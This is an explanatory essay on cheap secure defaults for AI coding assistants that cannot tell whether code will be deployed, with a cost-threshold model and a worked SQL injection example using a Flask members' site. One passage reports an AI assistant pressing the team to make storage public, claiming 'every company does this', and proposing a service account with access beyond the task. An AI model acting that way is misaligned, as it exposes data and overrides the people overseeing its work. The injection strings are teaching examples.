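# Cheap secure defaults for AI coding assistants that cannot tell whether code will be deployed

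## Why an assistant often cannot tell where its code will run

An AI coding assistant uses a large language model to write or change source code in response to instructions in ordinary language. Some assistants only complete a line that a programmer has started. Others, called agents, plan a task, run commands and edit many files with little supervision. Infosecurity Magazine cites February 2026 research by Laura Tacho in which 92.6% of software developers used an assistant at least once a month.

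The developer is the person who asks the assistant for code and decides what to do with it. The developer may never have programmed before. In "vibe coding", a term Andrej Karpathy introduced in early 2025, the developer describes what the software should do and often doesn't read the resulting code line by line (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, 2026). An end user is a person whose data the finished application holds and who takes no part in the conversation with the assistant.

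A prototype is code someone writes to try out or show an idea, with no settled plan to put it into production. An application is in production when real end users can reach it and it holds their data. A login page on a laptop, with a few made-up accounts, can lack every protection without harming anyone. If the same page moves to a public address and a few thousand people sign up, its flaws can harm them.

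Assistants often cannot tell from a request whether the code will be deployed, a problem called deployment uncertainty. A control is any single measure that prevents or limits an attack. A secure default is the secure version of a piece of code, which the assistant writes without being asked and the developer can change. The argument for cheap secure defaults is that the assistant does not need to resolve deployment uncertainty for some controls, because it can write the secure version every time if doing so places almost no burden on the developer.

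### A members' site with no stated purpose

Suppose a developer asks for a quick Flask and SQLite site where people can sign up, log in and search for other members. Flask is a small Python framework for web applications, and SQLite is a database that keeps everything in one file. The developer adds nothing about who the members are or where the site will run. A security choice arises in three places, and in the shortest code that works they might look like this:

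```python
# the search query
db.execute("SELECT name FROM members WHERE name LIKE '%" + term + "%'")

# the stored password, checked at login
if row["password"] == request.form["password"]:

# the session signing key
app.secret_key = "dev"
```

The search line builds a command in SQL, a database language, by inserting whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, such as making it return passwords along with names. The secure version uses a parameterized query, in which the program sends the command with placeholders and the database never treats the supplied values as part of the command.

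The login line compares the typed password with a stored copy, so the database file holds every member's password in readable form. Anyone who obtains the file can try those passwords on the members' email accounts too. A site can instead store a password hash, the result of a deliberately slow one-way transformation of the password.

When a member logs in, Flask gives the browser a cookie that records who has logged in, and signs it with the signing key so that nobody can alter it. Anyone who knows the key can forge a cookie for any member, and "dev" is easy to guess. The signing key is a secret, meaning a credential that the program needs in order to run, like an API key or a database password. The secure version keeps the key out of the source code and loads it when the program starts.

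Sign-up, login and the search for people all work with either version of these lines, so a developer who tries out the site cannot tell which version is running. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, trace more than half of the vulnerabilities they found in live applications to requirements like this, which the request does not state and which can be missing without any visible sign.

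### What the assistant can read

The developer's wording is the most direct evidence, but here it is mainly the word "quick", which may mean that the project is a throwaway experiment or equally that the developer wants the code soon. The features suggest deployment slightly more strongly, since sign-up and member search make sense only if other people will use the site. But a site with accounts and a login page is also a standard exercise in web programming courses.

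An assistant cannot conclude from words such as "demo" or "for now" that code will never be deployed. Deng and colleagues audited 200 publicly reachable applications and found 1,186 vulnerabilities, of which they attribute 174 to designs meant for demonstration. One application stored access tokens in the browser in base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and a code comment described this as good enough for a demo. Another 50 vulnerabilities came from work that was labelled temporary in the code and that nobody finished. One was a login route that admitted anyone who supplied a registered email address, with a reminder to add the password check later. The audit shows that code with such labels does get deployed, but it covered only live applications, so it cannot show what share of "demo" code goes live. It is also unclear how many of these comments repeat the developer's own words and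 how many the assistant supplied.

Some developers correctly use "prototype" for something that also meets the definition of production. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' writing, lists among people's motives quickly building demos and minimum viable products to test feasibility or market interest. Developers can test feasibility on a laptop, but to test market interest they need strangers to use the product, and on a site like this one those strangers leave an email address and a password.

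The phrase "ready for production" would be a much better signal. When Deng and colleagues replayed old tasks with those words added to the prompt, the share of runs that reintroduced a known flaw fell from 25.7% to 11.0%. But a developer has to know the phrase to use it. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, divided equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. Professionals vibe coded for work more often, so knowing who was asking would tell an assistant something about the code's purpose. But of the 96 respondents whom the researchers could match to a screening answer from four weeks earlier, 25 had put themselves in a different group. The only people who reported never checking generated code before use were non-developers, who are probably also the least likely to describe their plans in engineers' terms.

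Folder names are even weaker evidence of where code will run. A name like "scratch" or "test-app" reflects the plan on the first day, and changing it later brings no benefit and may break something. There is also often little time to change it. In the collection from which Deng and colleagues drew their sample, the median time between an application's first and last saved changes was 8.39 days.

Configuration files can be strong evidence that code will be deployed, as when a project contains the address of a live customer database or a script that publishes each change to a public website. Usually the evidence is less clear. Many starter templates include a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for packaging an application to run on a server, whether or not anyone intends to use it. A missing deployment file is also weak evidence, because platforms such as Lovable host the applications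 they generate and let developers publish from inside the platform.

Existing tests suggest that somebody expects the code to last, but students also write tests for coursework, assistants often add them unasked, and many small live sites have none. The assistant also has to look for signs like these. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a study of how the code in a repository (a project's files and their history) affects the security of new code, found that agents came across the relevant existing safeguard in only 27–36% of runs, because most of their searches were about functionality. The study did not measure whether agents noticed signs of deployment, so the inference is indirect. Still, an agent that searches mainly for the function it has to extend could easily miss those signs too.

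In the running example, the directory is empty, so the assistant has nothing to search. Every project starts that way, including those that later hold medical records. Deng and colleagues included an application in their collection only if an AI system had written its first saved change, so in each case an assistant was working when the project had little or no history to read. The code it wrote is then part of what later assistants read. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) isolates the effect of existing code by giving an agent the same task in variants of a repository that differ only in how secure the related code is. It reports that agents propagate existing vulnerabilities. A shortcut in the first version of the member search can therefore recur in the next ten queries, when the site does have members.

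### A decision the developer may not have made

The assistant can ask whether the code will be deployed. If the developer already knows that the site will go live, the answer settles the question and the assistant writes the secure version. A "no" is less reliable, because a prototype by definition has no settled plan behind it. A developer who answers "no, I'm just trying something" is predicting a decision that hasn't been made yet.

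Suppose the members' site is for a running club. On Tuesday the developer wants to see whether such a site is possible at all, and truthfully says so. By Saturday it works rather well, and the developer sends the link to the club. Nothing prompts the developer to go back and correct what they told the assistant on Tuesday. Whether the code is deployed also depends partly on the assistant's own work, since people are more inclined to put a prototype into use when it turns out well.

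The literature on vibe coding also describes both prototyping and production use. Of the 110 sources in which Siddeeq and colleagues found something about contexts of use or constraints, 56 discuss vibe coding in prototyping, 43 in production and 17 in both. These figures count sources, so they don't show what proportion of applications falls into each category. But they make it hard to assume that someone who is vibe coding is only experimenting. Siddeeq and colleagues include production use among the subjects that future research should evaluate.

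Asking also has practical limits. An agent in the middle of a long task may have nobody available to answer, and a developer who gets a question before every database query will soon stop reading the questions. Even after a developer sincerely answers "no", the code might still be deployed later. That chance matters if it exceeds the threshold probability, the probability of deployment above which the secure version has the lower expected loss.

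### Prototypes and generated applications that went live

*The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026), published by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a tool for assembling marketing videos that someone in the company's marketing department built with Gemini, Replit AI and Claude. The tool began as a hackathon prototype, but the company then asked Koul, Moss and their team to scale it up for use across its 10,000 employees.

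Two of the AI's suggestions stopped the work. The first was to make a storage area public, or open to anyone with the link. When the team objected, the AI answered that every company does this, and it offered a private alternative only after the team firmly refused. The second would have let a service account, an identity that programs use to log in to cloud services, issue itself access tokens for databases and other resources that the task did not need. The team noticed this before running the code. After the repairs, the tool went out to 150 people during the hackathon.

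Koul and colleagues document a prototype that acquired end users because it impressed somebody, which is the sequence that makes the developer's first answer unreliable. Their conditions were about the best one could hope for, since specialists reviewed the application before release and the two mistakes came up during that review, but the running club has no such team. The account is very weak evidence of how often this happens, because it is a single case and they wrote it up because something nearly went wrong.

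Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for traces that two tools, Claude Code and Lovable, leave in a project, and found 74,800 repositories. They removed tutorials, examples and repositories that were very small, very large or barely documented, and kept only applications in which AI had written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines. Of the 9,041 that remained, 1,007 (11.14%) contained a working link to a live deployment.

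The sample is biased in more than one direction, so this rate can't be read as the probability that the members' site will go live. The filters required at least 10 saved changes and 500 lines of code and favoured projects likely to see use, which excluded the many snippets that people request, run once and forget. Including them would lower the rate, perhaps by a lot. Other limits could have made the rate too low. The collection holds only open-source projects, and many commercial applications are kept in private repositories. The researchers also counted a site as not deployed if its repository didn't link to it or if its developer published it after they had looked.

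Deployed code is also not always in production. A reachable link may lead to a portfolio piece that has no accounts and holds nobody's data. So the 11% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the rate for requests like the one in the example, though it is good evidence that the rate among substantial projects is far from zero. Even a small rate can mean many applications. Lovable reported more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, according to a figure that Deng and colleagues cite. If one in a hundred of those reached production, that would be a thousand a day.

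Moltbook illustrates what can be at stake when one of them does. It was a social network for AI agents that became famous within days in early 2026, and its founder announced that he had not written a line of its code himself. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that it sends to every browser. The key came from Supabase, a hosted database service, which designs such keys to be public. They are safe as long as the application has row-level security, database rules that set which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set these rules, so the key gave access to the entire database.

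The exposed data included 1.5 million authentication tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other companies' services. Visitors could also write to the database, which the researchers confirmed by editing a live post. They contacted the maintainer on the evening of 31 January 2026, and the last fix was in place about three hours later. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the data before then.

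The Moltbook case shows an assistant's omission affecting thousands of people, but it doesn't establish that deployment uncertainty caused the omission. Nothing in Wiz's report suggests that the founder thought of Moltbook as a prototype, and Wiz doesn't say what he told the assistant about his plans. How much work the missing control would have taken is also debatable. Wiz attributes the exposure to a single configuration setting, yet its timeline lists four rounds of repair across different groups of tables, with write access still open after the first two. That looks more like an application-level control, which needs new components, state or configuration across the application, than a line-level control, which replaces one line or call with another and changes nothing else, as the parameterized query in the member search does. Cases like this one also can't provide a base rate, however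 many accumulate, because they become public only when an exposure has happened.

### From fail-safe defaults to secure by default

The idea of choosing the safe setting before anyone has considered the particular case long predates AI coding assistants. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them is "fail-safe defaults", which means that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. The paper credits this principle to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the passage in *Principles* for a university course in computer security.

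Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons. First, the designers of any large system will fail to think properly about some objects, and the default then determines who can access them. Second, an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas an error in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let in someone who should stay out, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The flaw in the members' site's search line can go unnoticed in the same way. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access decisions inside a running system, so applying their principle to the code an assistant chooses to write extends it, but their reasoning about unconsidered cases and silent failures still applies well.

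In April 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine partner agencies, from seven countries in all, issued joint guidance to software manufacturers titled *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. The guidance defines products as secure by default when they resist the prevalent methods of attack "out of the box", at no extra charge and without further steps by users. It compares this to seatbelts, which come with every new car. It also recommends parameterized queries.

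Manufacturers have long supplied "hardening guides", which list the settings a customer must change to make a product safe, but many customers never learn that the guides exist. CISA's guidance asks manufacturers to replace them with "loosening guides". The product would arrive in its safe state, and the guide would explain which protections the customer may relax and at what risk. This proposal bears closely on what an assistant should do after writing the secure version of some code, since the developer can still change that default. CISA later announced an expanded edition of the guidance with 17 US and international partners, but has since archived the announcement with a notice that archived material may not reflect current policy.

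The guidance assumes a manufacturer and a customer, but a developer who uses an assistant is both. The developer is a customer of the company behind the assistant and the manufacturer for the members of the running club, and may well never have heard of a hardening guide. At the 2026 RSA Conference, a large security industry meeting, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called for safeguards that would let AI tools write software that is secure by design, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Wiz suggested more narrowly, based on the Moltbook case, that assistants could turn on row-level security by default when they generate Supabase databases.

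## When the cost comparison makes the deployment question unnecessary

If assistants turned on row-level security by default, as Wiz suggested, some developers would spend time protecting projects that nobody else ever sees. Any secure default has this drawback. Whether the protection is worth the time seems to depend on the chance that the code reaches production, which the assistant doesn't know. For some controls, though, the answer is the same at almost any chance of deployment, and a little algebra shows which ones.

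### The threshold probability

Suppose a secure version of some code includes a particular control and a quick version leaves it out. The probability that the code goes to production is p. The secure version costs c0 more than the quick one if the code stays a prototype and c1 more if it goes live. These can differ because some controls cost almost nothing until real traffic arrives. In production, the control lowers the probability of a breach by r, and a breach causes a total loss of L across everyone it harms. Leaving the control out of code that goes live therefore adds an expected loss of rL.

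The secure version has an expected cost of (1 − p)c0 + p·c1, and the quick version has an expected cost of p·rL. The secure version is cheaper when

```
p(rL − c1) > (1 − p)c0
```

The left side is the net saving if the code goes live, weighted by the chance that it does. The right side is the effort wasted on a prototype, weighted in the same way. Solving for p gives the threshold probability:

```
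p* = c0 / (c0 + rL − c1)
```

This assumes that rL exceeds c1. If it doesn't, the control costs at least as much as it saves even in production, so the assistant can leave it out whether or not the developer plans to deploy the code.

Doctors face the same problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient before they know whether the patient has the disease. Pauker and Kassirer described a threshold for this decision in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* explains that their version compares the expected value of treating with that of not treating. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who isn't. Substituting rL − c1 for B and c0 for H gives the formula above. The threshold is very low when H is small compared with B, as with a harmless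 drug for a dangerous disease or a cheap control against a costly breach.

### A one-minute control and a four-hour control

In this invented example, the developer's time is worth $120 an hour and a control takes one minute of it, mostly to read a slightly unfamiliar line. The control therefore costs $2 whether or not the code goes live. It lowers the chance of a breach by five percentage points, and a breach would cost $50,000, so rL is $2,500. The threshold is 2/2,500, or 0.08%, so the secure version is the better choice if more than one in 1,250 such projects reaches production.

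A different control takes four hours to set up and test, which costs $480, and lowers the chance of the same breach by two percentage points, so rL is $1,000. Its threshold is 480/1,000, or 48%. Here the assistant needs a fairly good estimate of p, because 30% and 60% are both believable for a site like the running club's and lead to opposite choices.

The result for the one-minute control holds even if the inputs are far off. If rL were only $250, a tenth of the assumed figure, the threshold would rise to 0.8%. p matters only when several errors combine to raise the threshold. With an rL of $25 and a control that takes five minutes, the threshold is 40%, and the assistant again has to guess whether the developer plans to deploy the code.

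### What an answer would be worth

An assistant that knew the code's future would write the secure version only for code that goes live. Compared with always writing the quick version, that saves p(rL − c1) on average. An assistant that doesn't know has to choose one version for both futures. It can always write the quick version, which saves nothing, or always write the secure version, which saves p(rL − c1) − (1 − p)c0. Subtracting the better of these two from what the informed assistant saves gives the value of knowing:

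```
min[p(rL − c1), (1 − p)c0]
```

If the secure version is already the better guess, knowing whether the code will be deployed only prevents spending c0 on a prototype, an expected saving of (1 − p)c0. If the quick version is the better guess, it only prevents leaving live code unprotected. The value of knowing is the smaller of the two expected savings, so it is at most (1 − p)c0, which can't exceed c0. A question that costs more than c0 is therefore never worth asking just to learn whether the code will be deployed.

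| Chance of production | One-minute control: better guess | Value of knowing | Four-hour control: better guess | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | secure | $1.98 | quick | $5.20 |
| 10% | secure | $1.80 | quick | $52 |
| 50% | secure | $1.00 | secure | $240 |

These values assume a perfectly reliable answer. A developer at the keyboard might answer a short question in thirty seconds, at a cost of $1, and by the table's figures that would sometimes be worth it even for the one-minute control. But a "no" only predicts that the code won't be deployed. If 1% of the people who say no deploy it anyway, the chance of deployment is still well above the 0.08% threshold. The assistant should then write the secure version whichever answer it gets, so asking gains nothing.

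In medicine, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* similarly treats a test as useful only if its result is likely to affect how doctors manage the patient. For the four-hour control, a "no" that is wrong 1% of the time changes the choice, so it can be worth asking whether the code will be deployed.

One answer can also inform several choices, and its value is then at most the sum of the c0 of all the controls that depend on it. Ten one-minute controls raise the limit to $20, while a single four-hour control raises it by $480. When an assistant has a good reason to ask about deployment, it will usually be an expensive control.

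### Research on when coding assistants should ask

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built this kind of calculation into an AI agent in *Value of Information*. The agent estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its final decision, subtracts a fixed penalty for interrupting the user, and asks only if the result is positive. They tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, but not on coding, and valued a correct diagnosis ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

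*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) added the possibility that the user corrects the agent after it has acted. When corrections took little effort, the agent calculated that asking first often brought no benefit. This favours acting without asking, but it matters which version the assistant writes, because a developer can see an annoying secure default and ask for something simpler, but sees nothing to correct in the quick version.

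A question interrupts the developer, takes time to answer and delays tasks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) counts these effects separately in its model of one person supervising several agents. The paper proves that no policy that looks at each task on its own is optimal in this model, because all the questions compete for the same person's attention. A trivial question about a login page can delay a question that only the developer can settle.

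*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10–15 minutes after on-screen interruptions to bug fixes and 30–60 minutes after interruptions to architecture and security tasks. At $120 an hour, a 10-minute recovery costs $20, ten times as much as the one-minute control. The cost is probably lower for someone who is only waiting for the assistant to finish.

People may also stop thinking much about such questions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. This evidence is indirect, because approving an action is different from describing one's plans.

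Some questions are clearly worth asking. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000, in which the client's first message left out important requirements. Across nine models, those that understood the requirements better after questioning a simulated client also delivered working software more often (a correlation of 0.89). Stronger models may be better at both, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much the questions contributed.

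*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured essential details in existing programming tasks and gave agents a way to ask for them. The four models tested, all leading systems in spring 2026, solved 67–85% of the software engineering tasks when they had all the information, but 1–9% when they had to decide what to ask.

But Trinh and colleagues accepted a gap only if an agent could neither look up nor guess the right answer. For example, there may be several reasonable ways to handle a malformed version number and none that is safe to assume. When the choice is between a parameterized query and a pasted-together string, however, the parameterized query is acceptable whether or not the code is deployed. The low scores are a good reason to train agents to ask more often about requirements like the version number rule, but they have little bearing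 on security controls that are easy to add.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from real bug reports, and an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Yet asking more questions about requirements often brought no improvement or made results worse. They trained a small model to prefer questions that affect the outcome and that the user can realistically answer, and it matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. A question about deployment can fail to meet both criteria, because the answer doesn't matter when a security control takes little effort to add, and a developer without a settled plan can't answer it.

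*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter filter. For each possible question, the method takes two plausible answers, generates three programs for each, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups of programs reliably produce different results. With only a prompt to ask when necessary, GPT-5.5 asked questions that were on target 59% of the time but covered only 15% of the information it needed. The filter raised coverage to 37% and lowered the share of on-target questions to 50%.

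This filter would probably drop a question about deployment, because the secure and quick versions of the member search return the same names for any ordinary search. Dropping the question does no harm for the one-minute control, but for the four-hour control the filter could discard a question worth up to $250.

If an assistant does need to ask, it should ask early. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents missing information at different points in long tasks. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent was 10% of the way through, and any information that arrived after the midpoint left agents worse off than if they had never asked. Whether an application is meant for real people is presumably information about its goal.

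*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, and found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Agents may already save their questions for harder work. Claude Code asks questions more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on a study by Anthropic.

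### No cost and almost no cost

In decision theory, one option dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. If a control is worth having in production and its c0 is exactly zero, it dominates the quick version, because its threshold is zero and so any chance of deployment is enough to justify it. If the secure version also saves the developer trouble in a prototype, c0 is negative and the secure version is strictly dominant, meaning better in every case. Nobody then has to estimate p or L, only to agree that a breach would be bad.

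A threshold of 0.08% looks almost the same, but the argument for it is weaker because it relies on an estimate of rL and gives the wrong answer for some projects. For example, someone writing a deliberately vulnerable page for a security class can be certain that it will never hold real data. In that case, the control wastes $2 and spoils the exercise.

A line-level control that costs $2 is cheap but not free. Although many developers would not notice the $2, such costs add up across many controls, and they can give a developer a reason to refuse one.

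### Who pays and who bears the loss

The formula adds together costs that fall on different people. The developer bears c0 and c1, but if the running club's database leaks, much of L falls on the members.

A developer who counts only their own losses will therefore reach a higher threshold. If the developer would bear 2% of the $2,500 loss that the one-minute control prevents, or $50, the threshold rises from 0.08% to 4%. With the four-hour control, a developer who bears 40% of the loss would spend $480 to avoid losing $400, and so would never choose the secure version, even for a site that is certain to go live. Neither decision involves dishonesty or carelessness, but both leave out losses that matter to the members.

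American negligence law has a well-known test with the same structure. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeals court considered a barge that had broken loose and sunk in New York Harbor with no attendant aboard. Judge Learned Hand proposed that an owner who fails to take adequate precautions is negligent if the burden of taking them, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the resulting injury, L. In the terms used here, B is the expected cost of the secure version, and P is p times r. L includes harm to other people's property, so an owner can't count only their own losses.

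A British case is an even closer parallel to the one-minute control. In *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, which the Privy Council decided in 1966, oil that had leaked from a ship in Sydney Harbour caught fire and damaged two other vessels. The chance of a fire had been very small, but the judges held the ship's operators liable because stopping the leak would have cost nothing, and a reasonable person ignores a small risk of serious harm only for a good reason, such as considerable expense. These cases are parallels in reasoning only, since they concern the duties of shipowners and don't settle who is liable for code that an assistant wrote.

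Because end users bear the loss, the assistant has a good reason to use a minute of the developer's time without asking. The same fact is a much weaker reason to use four hours without telling the developer, who ought to know what those hours are for and may have a better use for them.

### A habit that applies to many projects

A programmer who hashes a password decides for one application, but an assistant tends to respond in similar ways to similar requests, so its habit works as a policy for all of them. The relevant p is then the share of those requests whose code ends up in production, and it no longer matters much that nobody can predict whether this running club will deploy its code.

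If an assistant gets 10,000 requests like the one for the members' site and 1% of the sites go live, always including the one-minute control costs $20,000 in developers' time and prevents $250,000 in expected losses. Asking every developer first whether the site will go live would also cost $20,000 if each question took a minute, and the assistant would still have to write the secure version for everyone who says yes.

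Developers often keep what the assistant wrote, although they could correct a bad habit in each project. In 41% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, agents had written more than 99% of the code that developers saved to the project. The share of such sessions grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. The developers studied are early adopters who work in public, so the figures may differ for others.

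### Whether a large enough loss can justify anything

As L grows, the threshold falls towards zero for any control, however expensive. If someone insists that a breach of the members' site could cost a hundred times as much, the four-hour control's threshold falls from 48% to 0.48%, and the assistant should apparently build it into every class exercise. A skeptic can fairly object that anyone could use this formula to justify any control by assuming a large enough L.

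The formula multiplies L by r, so a frightening breach is not a reason to add a control that would barely have made it less likely. L should also be the average loss across the applications that reach production from requests like this one, most of which are more like a running club's app than Moltbook.

That average is still hard to estimate, because a few very large breaches could make up most of it and nobody has good figures for how often they happen. This is a serious problem for the four-hour control, and the skeptic is right that an invented L proves nothing. For the one-minute control, we can leave out the very large breaches, because even with an rL of $250, the control is worth including if one project in 125 goes live. The argument for cheap secure defaults is strongest when it holds even with a modest estimate of the loss.

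### Whether small costs add up

Fifty one-minute controls take fifty minutes, which is a long time to add to a project that someone wanted to finish over lunch. If each control is worth the minute it takes, and adding one doesn't change the time or benefit of the others, then all fifty together are worth the fifty minutes. The $100 would be well spent on average, even if it annoyed most of the people who paid it.

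Controls affect one another. Once a parameterized query protects the member search, a filter that rejects suspicious search terms prevents very little further loss. If the filter still takes a minute but its rL is only $10, its threshold is 20%. The assistant should therefore judge each control by how much loss it prevents beyond the controls already in place. Even if the first controls on a list are obvious choices, some will be doubtful well before the fiftieth.

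The burden of adding controls can also grow faster than their number, because each one makes the code harder to follow and the next one harder to fit in. Most measurements of these side effects are for application-level controls. Developers also have some objection to unrequested work itself. Wu and colleagues found that one reason developers stepped in was that an agent had changed more than they asked for. Replacing one line inside the requested code is unlikely to provoke this objection, but adding a new component might.

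### Whether the developer can add security later

The most practical objection is that the developer can wait to secure the site until just before launch, and save the effort if it never launches. Software engineers traditionally reply that late fixes are far more expensive than early ones. A famous chart in Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) shows the cost of a fix rising about a hundredfold in large projects before the software is delivered.

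The evidence for that reply is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation of the effect back to Boehm's book or related work. They found that only one of the nine sources for the effect listed in a 2004 report on NASA projects used real project data. They then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 whose developers had logged each defect, the stage at which it entered the product, and how long it took to find, fix and check.

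They found no consistent or substantial increase in the time needed to resolve mistakes that were caught later. A mistake made during coding took a median of 10 minutes to resolve if someone caught it in code review and 16 minutes if they caught it in acceptance testing, when users try out the product. The slowest tenth of these fixes took at least 35 and 60 minutes, respectively. The only statistically distinguishable increase was for mistakes made in planning, which took 8 minutes to resolve at the first review and 24 minutes in unit testing, when developers test each part separately.

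These results don't carry over directly to a vibe-coded members' site. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a method built around planning, checklists and repeated reviews. Two of the researchers worked at the institute it comes from. The data stop before delivery, so they don't cover a site that already has members and their passwords. They also don't distinguish severe defects from trivial ones. Menzies and colleagues conclude only that one can't assume late fixes always cost more, and they accept that late fixes may still cost more in very large systems or badly run projects.

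Still, it would be unwise to rest the case for cheap defaults on expensive repairs. Suppose the control costs exactly as much to add just before launch as it does now. What remains is the possibility that nobody adds it. Let q be the probability that the developer does so in time. Waiting then saves c0 on every project that stays a prototype, and loses rL − c1 on every project that goes live without the control, so the threshold becomes

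```
p* = c0 / (c0 + (1 − q)(rL − c1))
```

If developers remember nine times out of ten, the threshold for the one-minute control rises from 0.08% to about 0.8%, which is still very low. It reaches 7% only if they remember 99 times out of 100. No study measures this rate (q) for people who vibe code. There is reason to doubt that it is that high, because the quick version gives no sign that anything is missing, and the live applications that Deng and colleagues audited still contained unfinished temporary work.

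For the four-hour control, the same nine-in-ten reliability raises the threshold from 48% to 90%, so a developer who has a dependable security check before launch is usually right to postpone the control.

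## Parameterized queries

The flaw in the running club's member search, which lets a visitor's text change the database command, is called SQL injection. *SQL Injections*, a University of Wisconsin course chapter, notes that these attacks recur every year even though the defense is surprisingly easy.

### How a search term becomes part of the command

The quick version of the search joins three pieces of text into one command:

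```python
db.execute("SELECT name FROM members WHERE name LIKE '%" + term + "%'")
```

If a visitor searches for "ann", the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT name FROM members WHERE name LIKE '%ann%'
```

Single quotes show where a piece of text begins and ends in SQL, and LIKE compares a name with a pattern in which % stands for any characters. The command therefore returns every member whose name contains "ann". If the visitor types `zzz' OR 'a' LIKE 'a` instead, the database receives this:

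```sql
SELECT name FROM members WHERE name LIKE '%zzz' OR 'a' LIKE 'a%'
```

The quote after "zzz" ends the pattern early, so the database treats OR as part of the command. The condition after OR checks whether the letter "a" begins with "a", which is true for every row. The search therefore lists the whole club, although nobody's name contains "zzz". The input adapts `tom' or '1'='1`, an example in the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. OWASP's example works in a query that looks for an exact match, but the percent sign at the end of this query would make its second condition false.

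This demonstration is harmless because an empty search also lists everyone. But a visitor could use the same flaw to add a second query that reads the password column.

An xkcd comic shows a more destructive case, in which a school loses its records because a pupil is named "Robert'); DROP TABLE students;--". *pyscg-0010*, a Python coding rule from the Open Source Security Foundation, reproduces this with a small program. Inserting the name deletes the table, so the program can't add the next pupil. The program uses `executescript`, which runs several commands in a row. The club's site uses `execute`, which accepts only one, so a visitor could read other data through the search but couldn't delete the table this way.

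### What happens when the database binds a value

The secure version puts a question mark where the pattern will go and passes the pattern separately:

```python
db.execute("SELECT name FROM members WHERE name LIKE ?", ("%" + term + "%",))
```

Python's `execute` then runs the query in three steps, which the SQLite documentation lists as separate functions. SQLite first compiles the command into byte-code, a small program that will carry out the query, before it receives the search term. Next it binds the pattern, storing it as data in the place that the question mark reserved. Finally it runs the byte-code and compares each name with the pattern.

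The command's structure is fixed before the visitor's text arrives, so a quote in that text is another character to search for. With the demonstration input, the search looks for a member whose name contains the entire string `zzz' OR 'a' LIKE 'a` and finds nobody.

Some database libraries offer placeholders without separating these steps. SonarSource, which makes code analysis tools, describes one such library, go-pg, in *why orms and prepared statements cant always win*. The library escapes each value, rewriting characters such as quotes so that the database takes them literally, and then inserts it into the command itself. The developer's code looks the same, but its safety depends on the library escaping every value correctly.

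Binding a value doesn't stop % from acting as a wildcard in a LIKE pattern, so a visitor who types a percent sign gets the full list of members from either version. That doesn't matter for the club, but a site that needed to prevent it could escape the percent sign.

### Comparing the two lines

The secure line has 77 characters and the quick one has 71. It needs no new library, setting or file.

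OWASP considers parameterized queries easier to understand than queries built by joining strings, although it cites no measurements. In this example, the quick version has single quotes inside double quotes on both sides of a variable, and a reader has to work out which ones match. The secure version keeps the SQL in one piece, but a newcomer has to learn what the question mark does. In Python, if the developer also leaves out the last comma, the library treats each character of the pattern as a separate value and reports the wrong number of values. Anyone who tries the search will see this error immediately, and an assistant can avoid it by using square brackets instead of the inner parentheses.

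The secure version also fixes an ordinary bug. When somebody searches for O'Brien, the quick version sends this:

```sql
SELECT name FROM members WHERE name LIKE '%O'Brien%'
```

The database takes `'%O'` as the whole pattern, can't parse what follows, and reports a syntax error, so the visitor gets an error page. The secure version finds O'Brien. In OpenSSF's test program, looking up the pupil whose name contains a quote also causes a syntax error in the unsafe version, while the parameterized version stores the full name and returns it.

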